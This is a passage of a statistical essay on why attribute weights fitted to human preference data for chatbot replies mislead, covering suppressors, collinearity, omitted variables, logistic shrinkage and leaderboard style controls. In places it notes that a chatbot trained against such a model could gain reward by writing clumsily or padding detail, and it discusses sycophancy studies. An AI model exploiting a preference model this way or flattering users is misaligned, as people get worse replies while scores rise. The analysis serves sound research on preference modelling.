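*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that even the optimal classifier gives a suppressor a non-zero weight, so unlimited data would not remove it. The variance inflation factor doesn't reveal the suppressor. If detail and readability have weights of 0.3 and zero when fitted separately, and their correlation r is 0.5, fitting them together gives weights of 0.4 and −0.2, with a variance inflation factor of only 1.33. In standardised units, a pure suppressor's weight is always r times the size of the weight it corrects, with the opposite sign when r is positive. Weakly correlated suppressors therefore get small weights, and the problem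 is worst among closely related attributes.

According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), suppressors often conflict with an expert's prior expectations, so expert knowledge cannot straightforwardly confirm or refute a model that uses them. In the published version's medical example, the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to tell whether a reading is unusual for that patient, and a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease might wrongly reject the model.

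The risk is greater for preference models because developers train chatbots to score well on them. In the polish example, the model's rule rewards less readable replies when detail ratings are equal (claim 1). A chatbot that learned to write clumsily while keeping its detail ratings high would gain reward without people liking its replies any better.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, identified the same problem in brain research. They distinguish a surgeon, who must know where in the brain a function originates before removing tissue, from someone who wants to read a patient's mental state from a brain recording. Weights that predict the mental state well can rely on channels unrelated to it, because those channels help to cancel noise, so it would be dangerous for the surgeon to use those weights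 to locate the function. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. With a single output, the result is proportional to each input's covariance with the model's score.

In the polish example, the converted figure for readability is zero, as it should be. However, an attribute's converted figure also includes the effects of attributes that tend to occur with it. If people cared only about detail, and longer replies tended to have more of it, length would get a positive figure too. Converted figures therefore describe which attributes accompany preferred replies, but don't separate their contributions.

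### The sycophancy regression

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had to deal with collinearity when they studied whether people's choices reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. They sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each attribute, GPT-4 judged which reply had more of it or whether they tied, giving a difference of 1, −1 or 0.

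The appendix lists 24 attributes (the main text gives 23), including "truthful", "polite", "funny" and "written with a higher reading age". Two of them concern whether a reply agrees better with the user's beliefs and preferences, one covering those the user stated explicitly and the other those the user implied.

Sharma and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic regression. This method starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each weight before any data. It then combines the prior with the choices to get a posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible. Their prior centred every weight on zero. They drew 6,000 sets of weights from the posterior, so they could see how uncertain each weight was and whether one weight tended to be higher when another was lower.

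The weights for explicit and implied agreement had the strongest correlation of any pair in the posterior, at about −0.3. Sharma and colleagues warned that the two attributes' individual effects "may be unreliable due to collinearity" and reported only the combined effect. On that measure, agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though authoritativeness was more predictive in some checks. No single attribute changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

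By the formulas above, the warning was cautious. With two attributes, the correlation between the weights is −r, so a weight correlation of −0.3 means that the attributes correlate at about 0.3 and the variance inflation factor is only 1.1. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that they had enough data to determine individual effects because the correlations among the other weights were generally weak, but that inference is less safe. If ten attributes all correlate with one another at 0.7, any two of their weights correlate at only about −0.11, yet the variance of every weight is three times what it would be without collinearity. Several of the study's attributes, such as "informative", "rigorous", "relevant" and "logically sound", could plausibly form such a group.

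They ran a more direct check by refitting the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and found consistent trends. This is reassuring, but any two refits share four fifths of their data, so the scatter among them should be only about half the standard error of the full fit.

Combining two weights also affects the ranking. Sharma and colleagues report the effect of agreement with the user as the effect of scoring higher on two attributes at once, but compare it with the effects of scoring higher on one. If they had also combined, say, "informative" and "rigorous", that pair might have ranked higher too. The study is good evidence that agreement with the user predicted choices on HH-RLHF when GPT-4's other ratings were equal, but weaker evidence about where agreement ranks among the attributes that predict choices.

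### Why good prediction does not vouch for the weights

Sharma and colleagues' model predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. This accuracy is weak evidence that the weights reflect what people value, because when attributes are collinear, very different weights can produce almost the same predictions.

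When the two attributes have a correlation of 0.95, the earlier weights of 0.25 and 0.25 and the rival set of 0.65 and −0.15 produce scores that correlate at about 0.97. The two sets favour different replies in about 8% of pairs, mostly close ones. If the first set is the true one, using the second raises the average log loss (the penalty that logistic regression minimises) by only about 0.002 per comparison. Few researchers would notice this change, since random guessing has a log loss of 0.693.

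*Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974) reported that linear formulas with random weights of the right sign could compete with expert judges at predicting outcomes such as students' grades, and that equal weights did better still. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) argued that equal weights lose little accuracy if the predictors all point in the right direction and correlate positively.

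Suppose the true weights on five standardised attributes are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, and every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5. The correctly weighted sum and an unweighted sum then have a correlation of 0.98. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the correlation is still 0.90. The unweighted sum would therefore order most replies in nearly the same way, even though it treats the most important attribute as equal to one with a fifth of its weight.

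*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of judging synthetic speech, asked listeners to compare two Japanese recordings of the same sentence against an English original. The listeners chose the better recording overall, and also judged the pair on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artefacts, with ties allowed. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the share of listeners who favoured the second recording from the share who favoured the first, then added the five differences without weights.

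On 302 comparisons, this plain sum predicted the overall majority choice with 93.0% accuracy on held-out data. A more flexible logistic model, with separate terms for each dimension's preferences and ties, reached 92.1% and had a slightly worse log loss (0.228 against 0.209). The accuracy gap is about three comparisons, so it is fair to conclude only that the flexible model had no advantage. In an English–Spanish version, where listeners agreed less, the plain sum reached 82.6%.

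The result doesn't show that listeners care equally about all five dimensions, since strongly unequal weights could predict almost as well, and 302 comparisons are too few to estimate many separate terms precisely. Listeners were also instructed to choose the overall winner before rating the dimensions. Some of them may have favoured their chosen recording on individual dimensions, which would make almost any sum of the five predict well. Huo and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish that the sum causes people's overall preferences or that the five dimensions are a complete list.

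Go and colleagues ran a test that looks closer to a check on the weights. They fitted two compositional models on separate halves of the data, with 10,000 comparisons in each. They then used one model to pick the best of up to 256 replies and compared the two models' scores for the winner. The scores agreed closely, much more so than those of two conventional neural preference models. The researchers attribute this to the small number of coefficients, which limits how much noise the model can fit. But they compared total scores and didn't report whether the two sets of weights matched.

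A follow-up experiment suggests that the weights could have differed. Go and colleagues shrank the training sets and found that their models' scores became consistent once there were more than about 500 comparisons. With 500 comparisons and no penalty, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.09 even without collinearity, again assuming attribute differences with a standard deviation of 1. Nine of the 14 weights in their GPT-3.5 model are about that size or smaller. Two models trained on 500 comparisons could therefore agree well on total scores and still rank those nine attributes in quite different orders.

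Go and colleagues also varied the number of attributes, using Flan-T5's scores. Replies chosen with six attributes beat random ones 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for all 14, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggest that adding attributes may not have helped because the attributes overlap. A reader who had seen only the six-attribute model would have got a shorter account of what matters, and could not have told from its win rate that anything was missing.

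Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where different models fit the same data about equally well, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. His example was choosing the best five of 30 predictors for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many may predict almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

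*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) turns this observation into a procedure. It considers every model in a class that predicts nearly as well as a reference model, and reports the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among them, rather than the reliance of the single best model. The same idea applies to the weights of helpfulness and relevance. Among models whose log loss is within 0.002 of the best, the weight on helpfulness runs from about −0.15 to 0.65, while the sum of the two weights stays between 0.37 and 0.63. Publishing both ranges would show accurately how closely the choices determine each quantity.

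The choice among equally accurate models matters most when the attributes stop moving together. Training a chatbot against a preference model can cause this, since it favors any kind of reply that scores well. With weights of 0.25 on both helpfulness and relevance, training would push both up. With 0.65 on helpfulness and −0.15 on relevance, it would push up helpfulness and reward lower relevance. The test with 256 replies only partly covers this case, because the replies all came from the same untrained language model and probably still had the usual correlations.

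### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to report more of what the regression already produces. Besides the weights, a paper can report an interval for each one, the variance inflation factors and the combined weight of overlapping attributes. Sharma and colleagues did most of this. The intervals may be so wide that they support few conclusions about single attributes. They also cover only sampling error, so a systematic error in the scorer can still move a weight far outside its interval, as in the example where two 4% shifts made the weight on relevance negative.

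Analysts can also combine attributes before fitting. Averaging helpfulness, relevance and grasp of the user's intent into one attribute called "answers the question" would give a stable weight. But averaging treats the three as equally important, and the analyst has to decide which attributes belong together. Combining near-synonyms is harmless, while combining detail and length, for example, could hide a real conflict. The two often rise together, although people may want the detail and dislike the length. The combined weight would then be close to zero, as if neither mattered.

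A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it divides the weight between overlapping attributes by a rule the analyst chose. A lasso, for example, tends to keep one of two overlapping attributes and drop the other.

Importance shares instead divide the model's overall success among the attributes, usually with Shapley values. The analyst fits the model with every possible subset of attributes, records how much each attribute improves the fit when it is added, and averages the improvement over every order in which the attributes can be added. In the example where a small change in the scorer moved the weights from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.65 and −0.15, the shares of explained variance move only from 50% and 50% to about 58% and 42%. There are 16,384 subsets of 14 attributes and almost 17 million of 24. Relative-weight analysis obtains similar shares with much less computation by replacing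 the attributes with the closest set of uncorrelated variables and then tracing the credit for the fit back to the original attributes.

Shares are steady because they contain less information than weights. They have no sign, so a reader can't use them to tell whether people favour an attribute or avoid it, or to compute the model's prediction. Suppressors also receive a share. In the example with separate weights of 0.3 for detail and zero for readability, readability gets about an eighth of the total, although it has no relation to people's choices.

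The last remedy replaces the attributes with new ones that don't overlap. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These components are uncorrelated in the data used to find them, so their weights don't inflate each other's variance. For helpfulness and relevance, the components are their sum and their difference. But converting the component weights back into weights on helpfulness and relevance brings back all the original uncertainty. If the analyst first drops the difference because it varies so little, the two attributes get equal weights by assumption, just as if they had been averaged.

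Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied this idea without named attributes. They started from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text (2,048 per reply for the smallest model they used). For about 550,000 pairs of replies, they subtracted the rejected reply's embedding from the preferred reply's and ran principal component analysis on the differences. Each resulting component serves as a scoring function for replies. To fit a new user, they weighted each component based on how well it alone predicted a handful of that user's choices.

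The method averaged 90.0% accuracy on a test of five kinds of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour, after seeing five examples of each. A single scoring function trained in the usual way averaged 71.4%. Random scoring functions, weighted by the same procedure as the method's, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from adapting to the examples and the rest from the principal components.

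The method loses the attributes' names. Component 9 was the best of the top 100 on both user-friendliness and humour, and component 12 was the best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues say that they did not examine each component by hand to identify the preference it stood for. They also acknowledge that principal component analysis looks for variation without using people's preferences, and that the sign of each direction is arbitrary. A component can therefore be important just because replies vary a lot along it. Its weight for a user is always positive and doesn't depend on what the other components already explain, so it isn't comparable with a regression weight.

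None of these remedies adds information about how people would trade helpfulness against relevance. For that, researchers need pairs in which one reply is more helpful and the other is more relevant. Adding 100 pairs in which one reply is a standard deviation better on helpfulness and a standard deviation worse on relevance would provide about four times as much information about this trade-off as the 1,000 ordinary comparisons in the earlier example. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, so someone has to write them or search for them, which randomised designs do systematically. People may also judge these unusual replies differently from the ones they normally see.

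## Weights that change when attributes are added or removed

The examples with helpfulness and relevance had both attributes in the model, but real lists always omit something that people respond to, and most include attributes that partly overlap. Adding or removing one attribute changes the weights on the rest, and a few formulas give the direction and rough size of the change.

### Leaving out something that matters

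Suppose people's choices depend on two attributes. A one-unit lead in detail adds 0.2 to the log-odds, and a one-unit lead in correctness adds 0.8. In the dataset, more detailed replies are usually more correct too: for each extra unit of detail, correctness is 0.5 units higher on average. If a researcher scores only detail, its weight comes out at about

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

In general, when a model omits an attribute, the weight on an included attribute equals its true weight plus the omitted attribute's weight times a slope. The slope is the average rise in the omitted attribute per unit of the included one. Statisticians call the added part omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if people don't respond to the omitted attribute or if that attribute doesn't rise or fall with the included one. The bias can also reverse a weight's sign. If people mildly disliked detail, with a true weight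 of −0.2, the same calculation would give +0.2.

The weight of 0.6 correctly describes a pattern in the choices (claim 2), since in new pairs from the same source the more detailed reply will win about as often as 0.6 implies. But it is wrong about causes (claim 3). If a chatbot adds detail without becoming more correct, the log-odds that people choose its reply rise by 0.2 per unit of detail, while the model's score rises by 0.6. A developer who trains a chatbot on this model's scores will therefore reward detail three times as much as people do.

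When several attributes are omitted, each adds its own term to the change in the remaining weights. Go and colleagues' attributes mostly correlate positively with one another, so in data like theirs, leaving out a good quality will usually inflate the weights on the other good qualities.

### Why logistic weights shrink

In linear regression, omitting an attribute that is unrelated to the others does no harm to their weights. Logistic regression is different, as Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explained to sociologists. The software can't observe how large the random error in people's choices is, so it assumes a variance of 3.29 (π²/3). When an attribute leaves the model, the variation it caused joins the error. The fit still assumes 3.29, and makes up for the extra variation by shrinking all the remaining weights:

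fitted weight = true weight × √(3.29 / (3.29 + s²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the omitted attribute's contribution. This is the problem of inconsistent choices again, because an attribute that nobody scored affects the weights in the same way as random picking.

Mood checked the formula on 1,000 artificial datasets of 10,000 observations each, with a true weight of 1.

| Standard deviation of the omitted term | Weight by the formula | Average weight in the simulations |
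|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The formula understates the shrinkage because the combined error no longer has the shape that logistic regression assumes. Another common approximation divides the true weight by √(1 + 0.346s²). It gives 0.65 in the last row, which is closer but still a little too high.

This happens because log-odds don't average the way probabilities do. Suppose correctness adds 2 to option 1's log-odds in half of the pairs, subtracts 2 in the other half, and is unrelated to detail. If the options tie on detail, option 1 wins 88% of the first group and 12% of the second, or 50% overall. If option 1 leads by one unit of detail, and detail's true weight is 1, it wins 95% and 27%, or 61% overall. For someone who doesn't know which replies are correct, going from 50% to 61% raises the log-odds by only 0.45, rather than 1.

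An omitted attribute has to be very influential to shrink the other weights this much. One whose contribution has a standard deviation of 2 would alone predict about 78% of choices. For comparison, Bravansky and colleagues found that the 14 attributes of Go and colleagues together predicted 68.9% of choices on HH-RLHF. Leaving out one attribute with a more typical standardised weight of 0.25 shrinks the others by only about 1%. Small omissions add up, though. Sixteen unrelated attributes whose contributions each have a standard deviation of 0.5 have a combined standard deviation of 2.

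According to Mood, omitting an attribute that is uncorrelated with the included ones preserves the signs and relative sizes of the weights within a model, but makes comparisons between models misleading. In an example with artificial data on university entry, adding students' sex to the model raised the weight on IQ from 0.80 to 0.99, although sex and IQ were uncorrelated. A reader comparing the two models might wrongly conclude that the first understated the weight on IQ because girls and boys differ in IQ.

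Sociologists disagree about how serious this is. Buis (2015) answered Mood in *Logistic regression*, a talk subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". Mood says that neither weight is inherently wrong. The smaller describes average behaviour over all students, and the larger describes students of the same sex. In a preference model, the smaller weight on detail suits someone predicting choices over all pairs, and the larger suits someone asking about replies that are equally correct. Reporting the average change in the win rate, as Movva and colleagues do, largely avoids the discrepancy. In the example above, a one-unit lead in detail raises the overall win rate by 11 points whether or not the model includes correctness.

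Bias and shrinkage usually occur together. In the opening example, if both attributes have a standard deviation of 1, three quarters of the variance in correctness is unrelated to detail. Shrinkage reduces the weight on detail in the smaller model from 0.6 to about 0.56. When the researcher adds correctness, that weight drops to 0.2, a change of 0.36, which understates the true bias of 0.4. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, warn against attributing such a change entirely to the added variable. They add to the smaller model the part of correctness that detail does not predict. Both models then make identical predictions and have the same scale, so the weight on detail drops from exactly 0.6 to 0.2.

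### Adding too much

A longer list of attributes is not always safer. If a researcher adds a broad attribute such as helpfulness to narrower ones, the weights on the narrower attributes no longer include the effect those attributes have by changing helpfulness.

Suppose the weights of 0.2 on detail and 0.8 on correctness arise partly because both attributes make a reply more helpful. With the other held fixed, each unit of detail raises helpfulness by 0.2 and each unit of correctness raises it by 0.6. In a model with all three attributes, the weights are 0.1 on detail, 0.5 on correctness and 0.5 on helpfulness. The weight on helpfulness now accounts for half of detail's original effect (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The remaining 0.1 is the effect detail has *apart from* making a reply more helpful, though few readers who see "detail: 0.1" will understand it that way.

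Adding back the missing 0.1 uses the same formula that produced omitted-variable bias, but here the larger number is the better guide to causes. Adding detail makes a reply more helpful but not more correct, so it causes the gain that comes through helpfulness but not the gain that comes through correctness. The scores and choices can't distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to know, or assume, how editing the reply would change its other attributes.

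Epidemiologists call reading every coefficient in a regression the same way the "Table 2 fallacy". The name comes from the second table in their papers, which usually lists the estimates from one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, use the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age in the model. They assume that smoking raises the risk of infection and that smoking, age and infection all affect strokes. The coefficient on HIV is then the total effect of infection. The coefficient on smoking covers only the part of its effect that does not run through HIV, and the coefficient on age covers only the part that runs through neither smoking nor HIV. A smoker who wants to know how much quitting would help needs the total effect of smoking, which the table doesn't contain.

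An epidemiologist usually cares most about one coefficient and can choose the other variables to estimate it well. In a preference model, every attribute's weight is of interest, so no single set of attributes is likely to be right for estimating all of them.

Westreich and Greenland also show that adding a variable can introduce bias. Their example involves an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke, but a similar bias can arise with replies. Suppose people like detail (0.2 per unit) and friendliness (0.3 per unit), and the scorer's helpfulness rating is the sum of the two. If the model includes detail and helpfulness but not friendliness, it can still recover friendliness by subtracting detail from helpfulness. The best-fitting model therefore gives helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and detail a weight of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Of two replies with the same helpfulness rating, the more detailed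 one must be less friendly, so it tends to lose. If the researcher had left out helpfulness as well, detail would correctly have had a positive weight.

Go and colleagues' list could have this problem because it includes "helpfulness" alongside 12 narrower attributes. The prompt for "enough detail" contains the phrase "provides enough detail to be helpful", so those two attributes overlap. With GPT-3.5's scores, helpfulness has the largest weight and understanding the user's intent has a weight of −0.008. The second weight covers only what understanding adds among replies that are equally helpful, relevant, specific and so on, so it doesn't show that people don't mind whether a chatbot understands them.

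### The attribute-count test

Go and colleagues tested how much the number of attributes affects predictions. They used Flan-T5's scores, started with helpfulness, and added the other attributes roughly in order of their weight in the full model. For each set of attributes, they fitted a new model and measured how often Claude 2 preferred that model's picks to random replies.

| Number of attributes | Win rate | Standard error |
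|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

The results are averages over five runs according to the text, but ten according to the caption. Go and colleagues interpret the gap between one attribute and 14 as a sign that breaking preference into parts helps. The largest gap in the table, between one attribute and six, is 4.7 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.8 points, so the test can't show that any list of attributes is better than another.

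The order in which attributes were added also favoured the short lists, because it came from a fit that had already used all 14. Attributes were added from the highest signed weight to the lowest, so readability came last with −0.120, although only five attributes have larger weights in absolute size.

Go and colleagues fitted five models but published the weights of only the one with the most attributes. Publishing the other four sets would have shown directly how the weight on helpfulness fell to 0.037 as other attributes were added. The attribute scores were already available, and fitting a logistic regression with 14 inputs takes very little computing time.

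### Fifty discovered attributes

Bravansky and colleagues derived their attributes from 1,000 preferred replies in HH-RLHF. GPT-4o compared each reply with five others and named five features that set it apart. The researchers grouped near-duplicates, dropped features found in fewer than 5% of replies, and kept the 50 that most helped another model reconstruct the texts. GPT-4 then rated replies on these features from 1 to 10.

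| Go and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight | Bravansky and colleagues | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | Includes educational content | 0.283 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | Implies a misunderstanding | −0.215 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | Has clear, distinct sections | 0.206 |
| Readability | 0.184 | Gives detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 |
| Length | 0.101 | Conveys a polite acknowledgement | 0.187 |

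Detail is the only attribute that clearly appears in both columns. Correctness ranks third in the left-hand column, but none of the ten largest weights that Bravansky and colleagues print is for an attribute about correctness. A reader might conclude from the left-hand column alone that people value help, detail and truth, or from the right-hand column alone that they value education, structure and politeness.

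In Bravansky and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, the 14 hand-written attributes and the 50 discovered ones predicted held-out choices about equally well (68.9% and 68.1%). Shorter lists of discovered attributes were less accurate (65.5% with 14 and 63.6% with five). Their win rates against random replies were similar, at 82% and 83% compared with 80% for the full 50, so win rate gives no reason to prefer one length over another.

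This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the attribute set, because the two columns also used different scorers and Bravansky and colleagues excluded attributes whose ratings had a standard deviation below 1. They also chose attributes for how well they describe the replies, regardless of people's choices, so the list can easily include features that only accompany what people respond to. The attribute "focuses on human behavior and nationality" has the sixth-largest weight, −0.122. People are unlikely to object to human behaviour as such, and a more plausible explanation is omitted-variable bias, with the attribute standing in for some quality of those replies that isn't on the list.

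### Style controls on LMArena

LMArena's leaderboard is a large-scale example of weights that change when attributes are added. It comes from a Bradley–Terry model with one coefficient for each chatbot, its strength, so the attributes are in effect "chatbot A wrote this reply", "chatbot B wrote this reply" and so on. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four inputs in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*: the differences between the two replies in length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 500 words against 520 counts as a small difference (0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (0.33).

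GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had the largest coefficient of the four attributes. Omitted-variable bias would explain the direction of these changes. If users tend to choose longer replies, leaving length out of the model raises the estimated strength of chatbots that write long replies.

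Whether the new ranking is fairer depends on the causal role of length. The three researchers call it a confounder, but add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment to a benchmark judged by a language model, estimating what the preference would be if both replies had the same length. It calls length a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. That word fits LMArena better, because the chatbot determines the length of its reply before users vote on it. A chatbot's style-controlled strength is therefore like the smoking coefficient in the stroke study, since both leave out the part of an effect that passes through a mediator. If a chatbot writes longer replies because it explains its reasoning, the control takes away credit that it earned. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length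 may go together with quality, as when a reply explains its reasoning, and say they hope to run randomised trials.

The list of controls has continued to change. In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now called Arena) added the number of emojis and a rating of each reply's tone, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena also reports a fit without the formatting terms, in which positive tone still had a strong positive coefficient. This is useful evidence because it lets readers compare the weight on tone under two lists of controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which covers a rival leaderboard, lists length, Markdown formatting and loading time as controls.

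In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the reply on the left and chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier turns. Arena added an input to control for each bias. These controls are easier to justify than a control for length, because neither a reply's position on the screen nor the company behind the earlier turns is part of the reply's quality.

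### Publishing the list with the weights

The invented example of detail, correctness and helpfulness can show what a more informative report would look like. Each row is a correct fit to the same choices by the same people. The figures leave out logistic shrinkage, which would reduce the weight of 0.6 to about 0.55 and the others by less.

| Attributes in the model | Detail | Correctness | Helpfulness |
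|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.6 | | |
| Detail, correctness | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Detail, helpfulness | 0.2 | | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"People give detail a weight of 0.2" is an incomplete statement, because an attribute's weight depends on what else is in the list. Researchers should therefore publish the weights with the full list of attributes, including any that a sparsity penalty removed, and the exact wording of each. The table shows that detail has a positive weight under every list, but its size varies with the other attributes included. A reader who knows that adding detail makes replies more helpful but no more correct can also tell that the second row answers the causal question.

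Printing the weights for every subset of 14 attributes is impractical, but fitting each attribute alone, the full list, and the full list without broad attributes such as helpfulness is enough to reveal most of the instability. Westreich and Greenland similarly recommend fitting separate models, each designed to give the total effect of one variable. If a weight keeps its sign and rough size across these lists, overlap with the other listed attributes probably isn't producing it. Unscored attributes can still bias the weight under every list.

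## Weights that change with the dataset and with the people in it

Two teams could use the same attributes and scorer and still publish different weights, because they collected different pairs of replies or asked different people to judge them. Movva and colleagues describe three steps in making a preference dataset: someone writes a prompt, language models usually produce the replies, and a person chooses between them. People's preferences enter only at the third step, so a weight that described only preferences would not depend on the first two.

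### When the choice of pairs matters

Suppose that everyone follows the weighted-sum rule with the same weights, that the list contains every attribute they respond to, and that the scores are accurate. As the number of comparisons grows, logistic regression then settles on those weights whichever pairs the researchers show, provided that each attribute varies within pairs and no attribute is an exact combination of the others. The choice of pairs still affects the precision of the weights. If most pairs tie on factuality, its weight will be uncertain but not systematically too high or too low.

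If two datasets give weights that differ by more than sampling error, at least one of these conditions must have failed, but the difference doesn't show which one.

The weighted-sum rule can fail even when nothing else is wrong. Suppose people want enough detail but don't care about getting more than that. On a ten-point scale, each point up to 5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and points above 5 add nothing. One team collects replies from a weak chatbot that all score between 1 and 5 on detail, and finds a weight of 0.5. Another collects replies from a better chatbot that all score between 5 and 10, and finds a weight of zero. A third has replies spread evenly from 1 to 10 and finds a weight of about 0.21.

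The same people could have made the choices in all three datasets. Users of the better chatbot already get enough detail, so someone comparing the first two datasets might wrongly conclude that they don't care about it. The weight of 0.21 is an accurate average over the third dataset, but no single point of detail is worth 0.21 to anyone. A developer who trained a chatbot on the first team's weight would keep rewarding extra detail long after people had stopped wanting it.

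### Evidence from ratings

There is good evidence that people's judgements often depart from a weighted sum. In a study by Keswani and colleagues (2025), cited by Kitch and Shah, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules when deciding how they would prioritise patients for kidney transplants. Kitch and Shah's method doesn't assume a weighted sum, so it can show where the relation between criterion ratings and the overall rating is non-linear.

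One analysis of Tripadvisor ratings varied one criterion at a time and held the others at three stars. Raising service from one star to two had a large effect on the overall rating, but raising any plotted criterion from four stars to five had almost none. A linear regression on reviews of bad hotels would therefore give service a much larger weight than one on reviews of good hotels.

Peer reviewers showed the opposite pattern. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other criteria were rated 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were rated 3 or 4. Kitch and Shah also used the data to select how close to linear the fitted function should be. They ended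 up with the least linear setting, and the fully linear one had the worst error on held-out reviews. So a criterion's weight would depend on whether the regression used mostly weak or mostly strong papers.

These results come from overall ratings rather than choices between two options, and preferences between chatbot replies may differ. But the two patterns are opposite, so readers can't apply a standard correction to a published weight.

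The mix of cases can also change the order of the weights, as Kitch and Shah proved. In the simplest version of their argument, two criteria matter equally because an item succeeds only if it meets both. Suppose evaluators judge 60 research proposals, of which 10 are both feasible and novel, 10 are only feasible and 40 are only novel. The first group scores 1 overall and the rest score 0. A linear regression without a constant term gives feasibility a weight of 0.44 and novelty 0.11 (a calculation for this example). Feasibility gets more weight because only 10 feasible proposals score 0, compared with 40 novel ones. If 40 proposals were only feasible and 10 were only novel, the weights would swap.

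Kitch and Shah apply the point to a study by Lane and colleagues (2023), which found that evaluators with expertise in one of the two relevant fields put more weight on novelty than those with expertise in both. If the rule is non-linear and the sample is unbalanced, the true difference could be the reverse. The coefficients therefore may not prove the finding, though Lane and colleagues could still be right.

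A more elaborate formula may not solve the problem. Kitch and Shah prove that for some non-linear preferences, even a model that transforms each criterion and includes every interaction between criteria can, in the worst case, do as badly as guessing, up to a constant factor. A simpler check for a single attribute is to fit its weight separately on pairs where both replies score low and on pairs where both score high. In the example about detail, the weights would be 0.5 and zero.

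### What a dataset can measure and what people express

Movva and colleagues made the broadest comparison of preference datasets, covering seven. Four are LMArena, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Reddit comments. Two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, come from projects that asked people to start conversations about values with a chatbot. The last is a mixture used to train the open Tulu 3 models. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions, so their results give little evidence of how much people care about correctness.

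They first subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's in each pair and trained the sparse autoencoder on the differences. They then showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values on a feature and asked what distinguished the replies. To test each description, a smaller model judged which reply fitted it better in each of 300 other pairs, and they kept the description only if the judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they fitted the separate regressions with length as a control, the only step that used people's choices.

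The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, and the third shows which ones people expressed. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but measured different preferences. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, prompted to write four replies with diverse values, and differed mainly in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. If a table of weights for Community Alignment has no row for refusals, we can't conclude that its annotators don't mind being refused, because the missing row reflects the replies they were shown.

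The feature names are only approximate. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features per dataset got a description that passed the test, compared with 4.9 when principal components replaced the autoencoder. The average correlation between a feature's values and the judgements based on its description was 0.33. The features that passed presumably had higher correlations, and a three-way judgement can't match a continuous number exactly. Still, a weight applies to the number the autoencoder computes, which may correspond only loosely to its label.

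Other checks support the labels. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a reply, and the autoencoder never saw these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features, and by their median ratings all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. A second training run with a different random seed produced similar features on HH-RLHF.

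### Attributes whose sign changes

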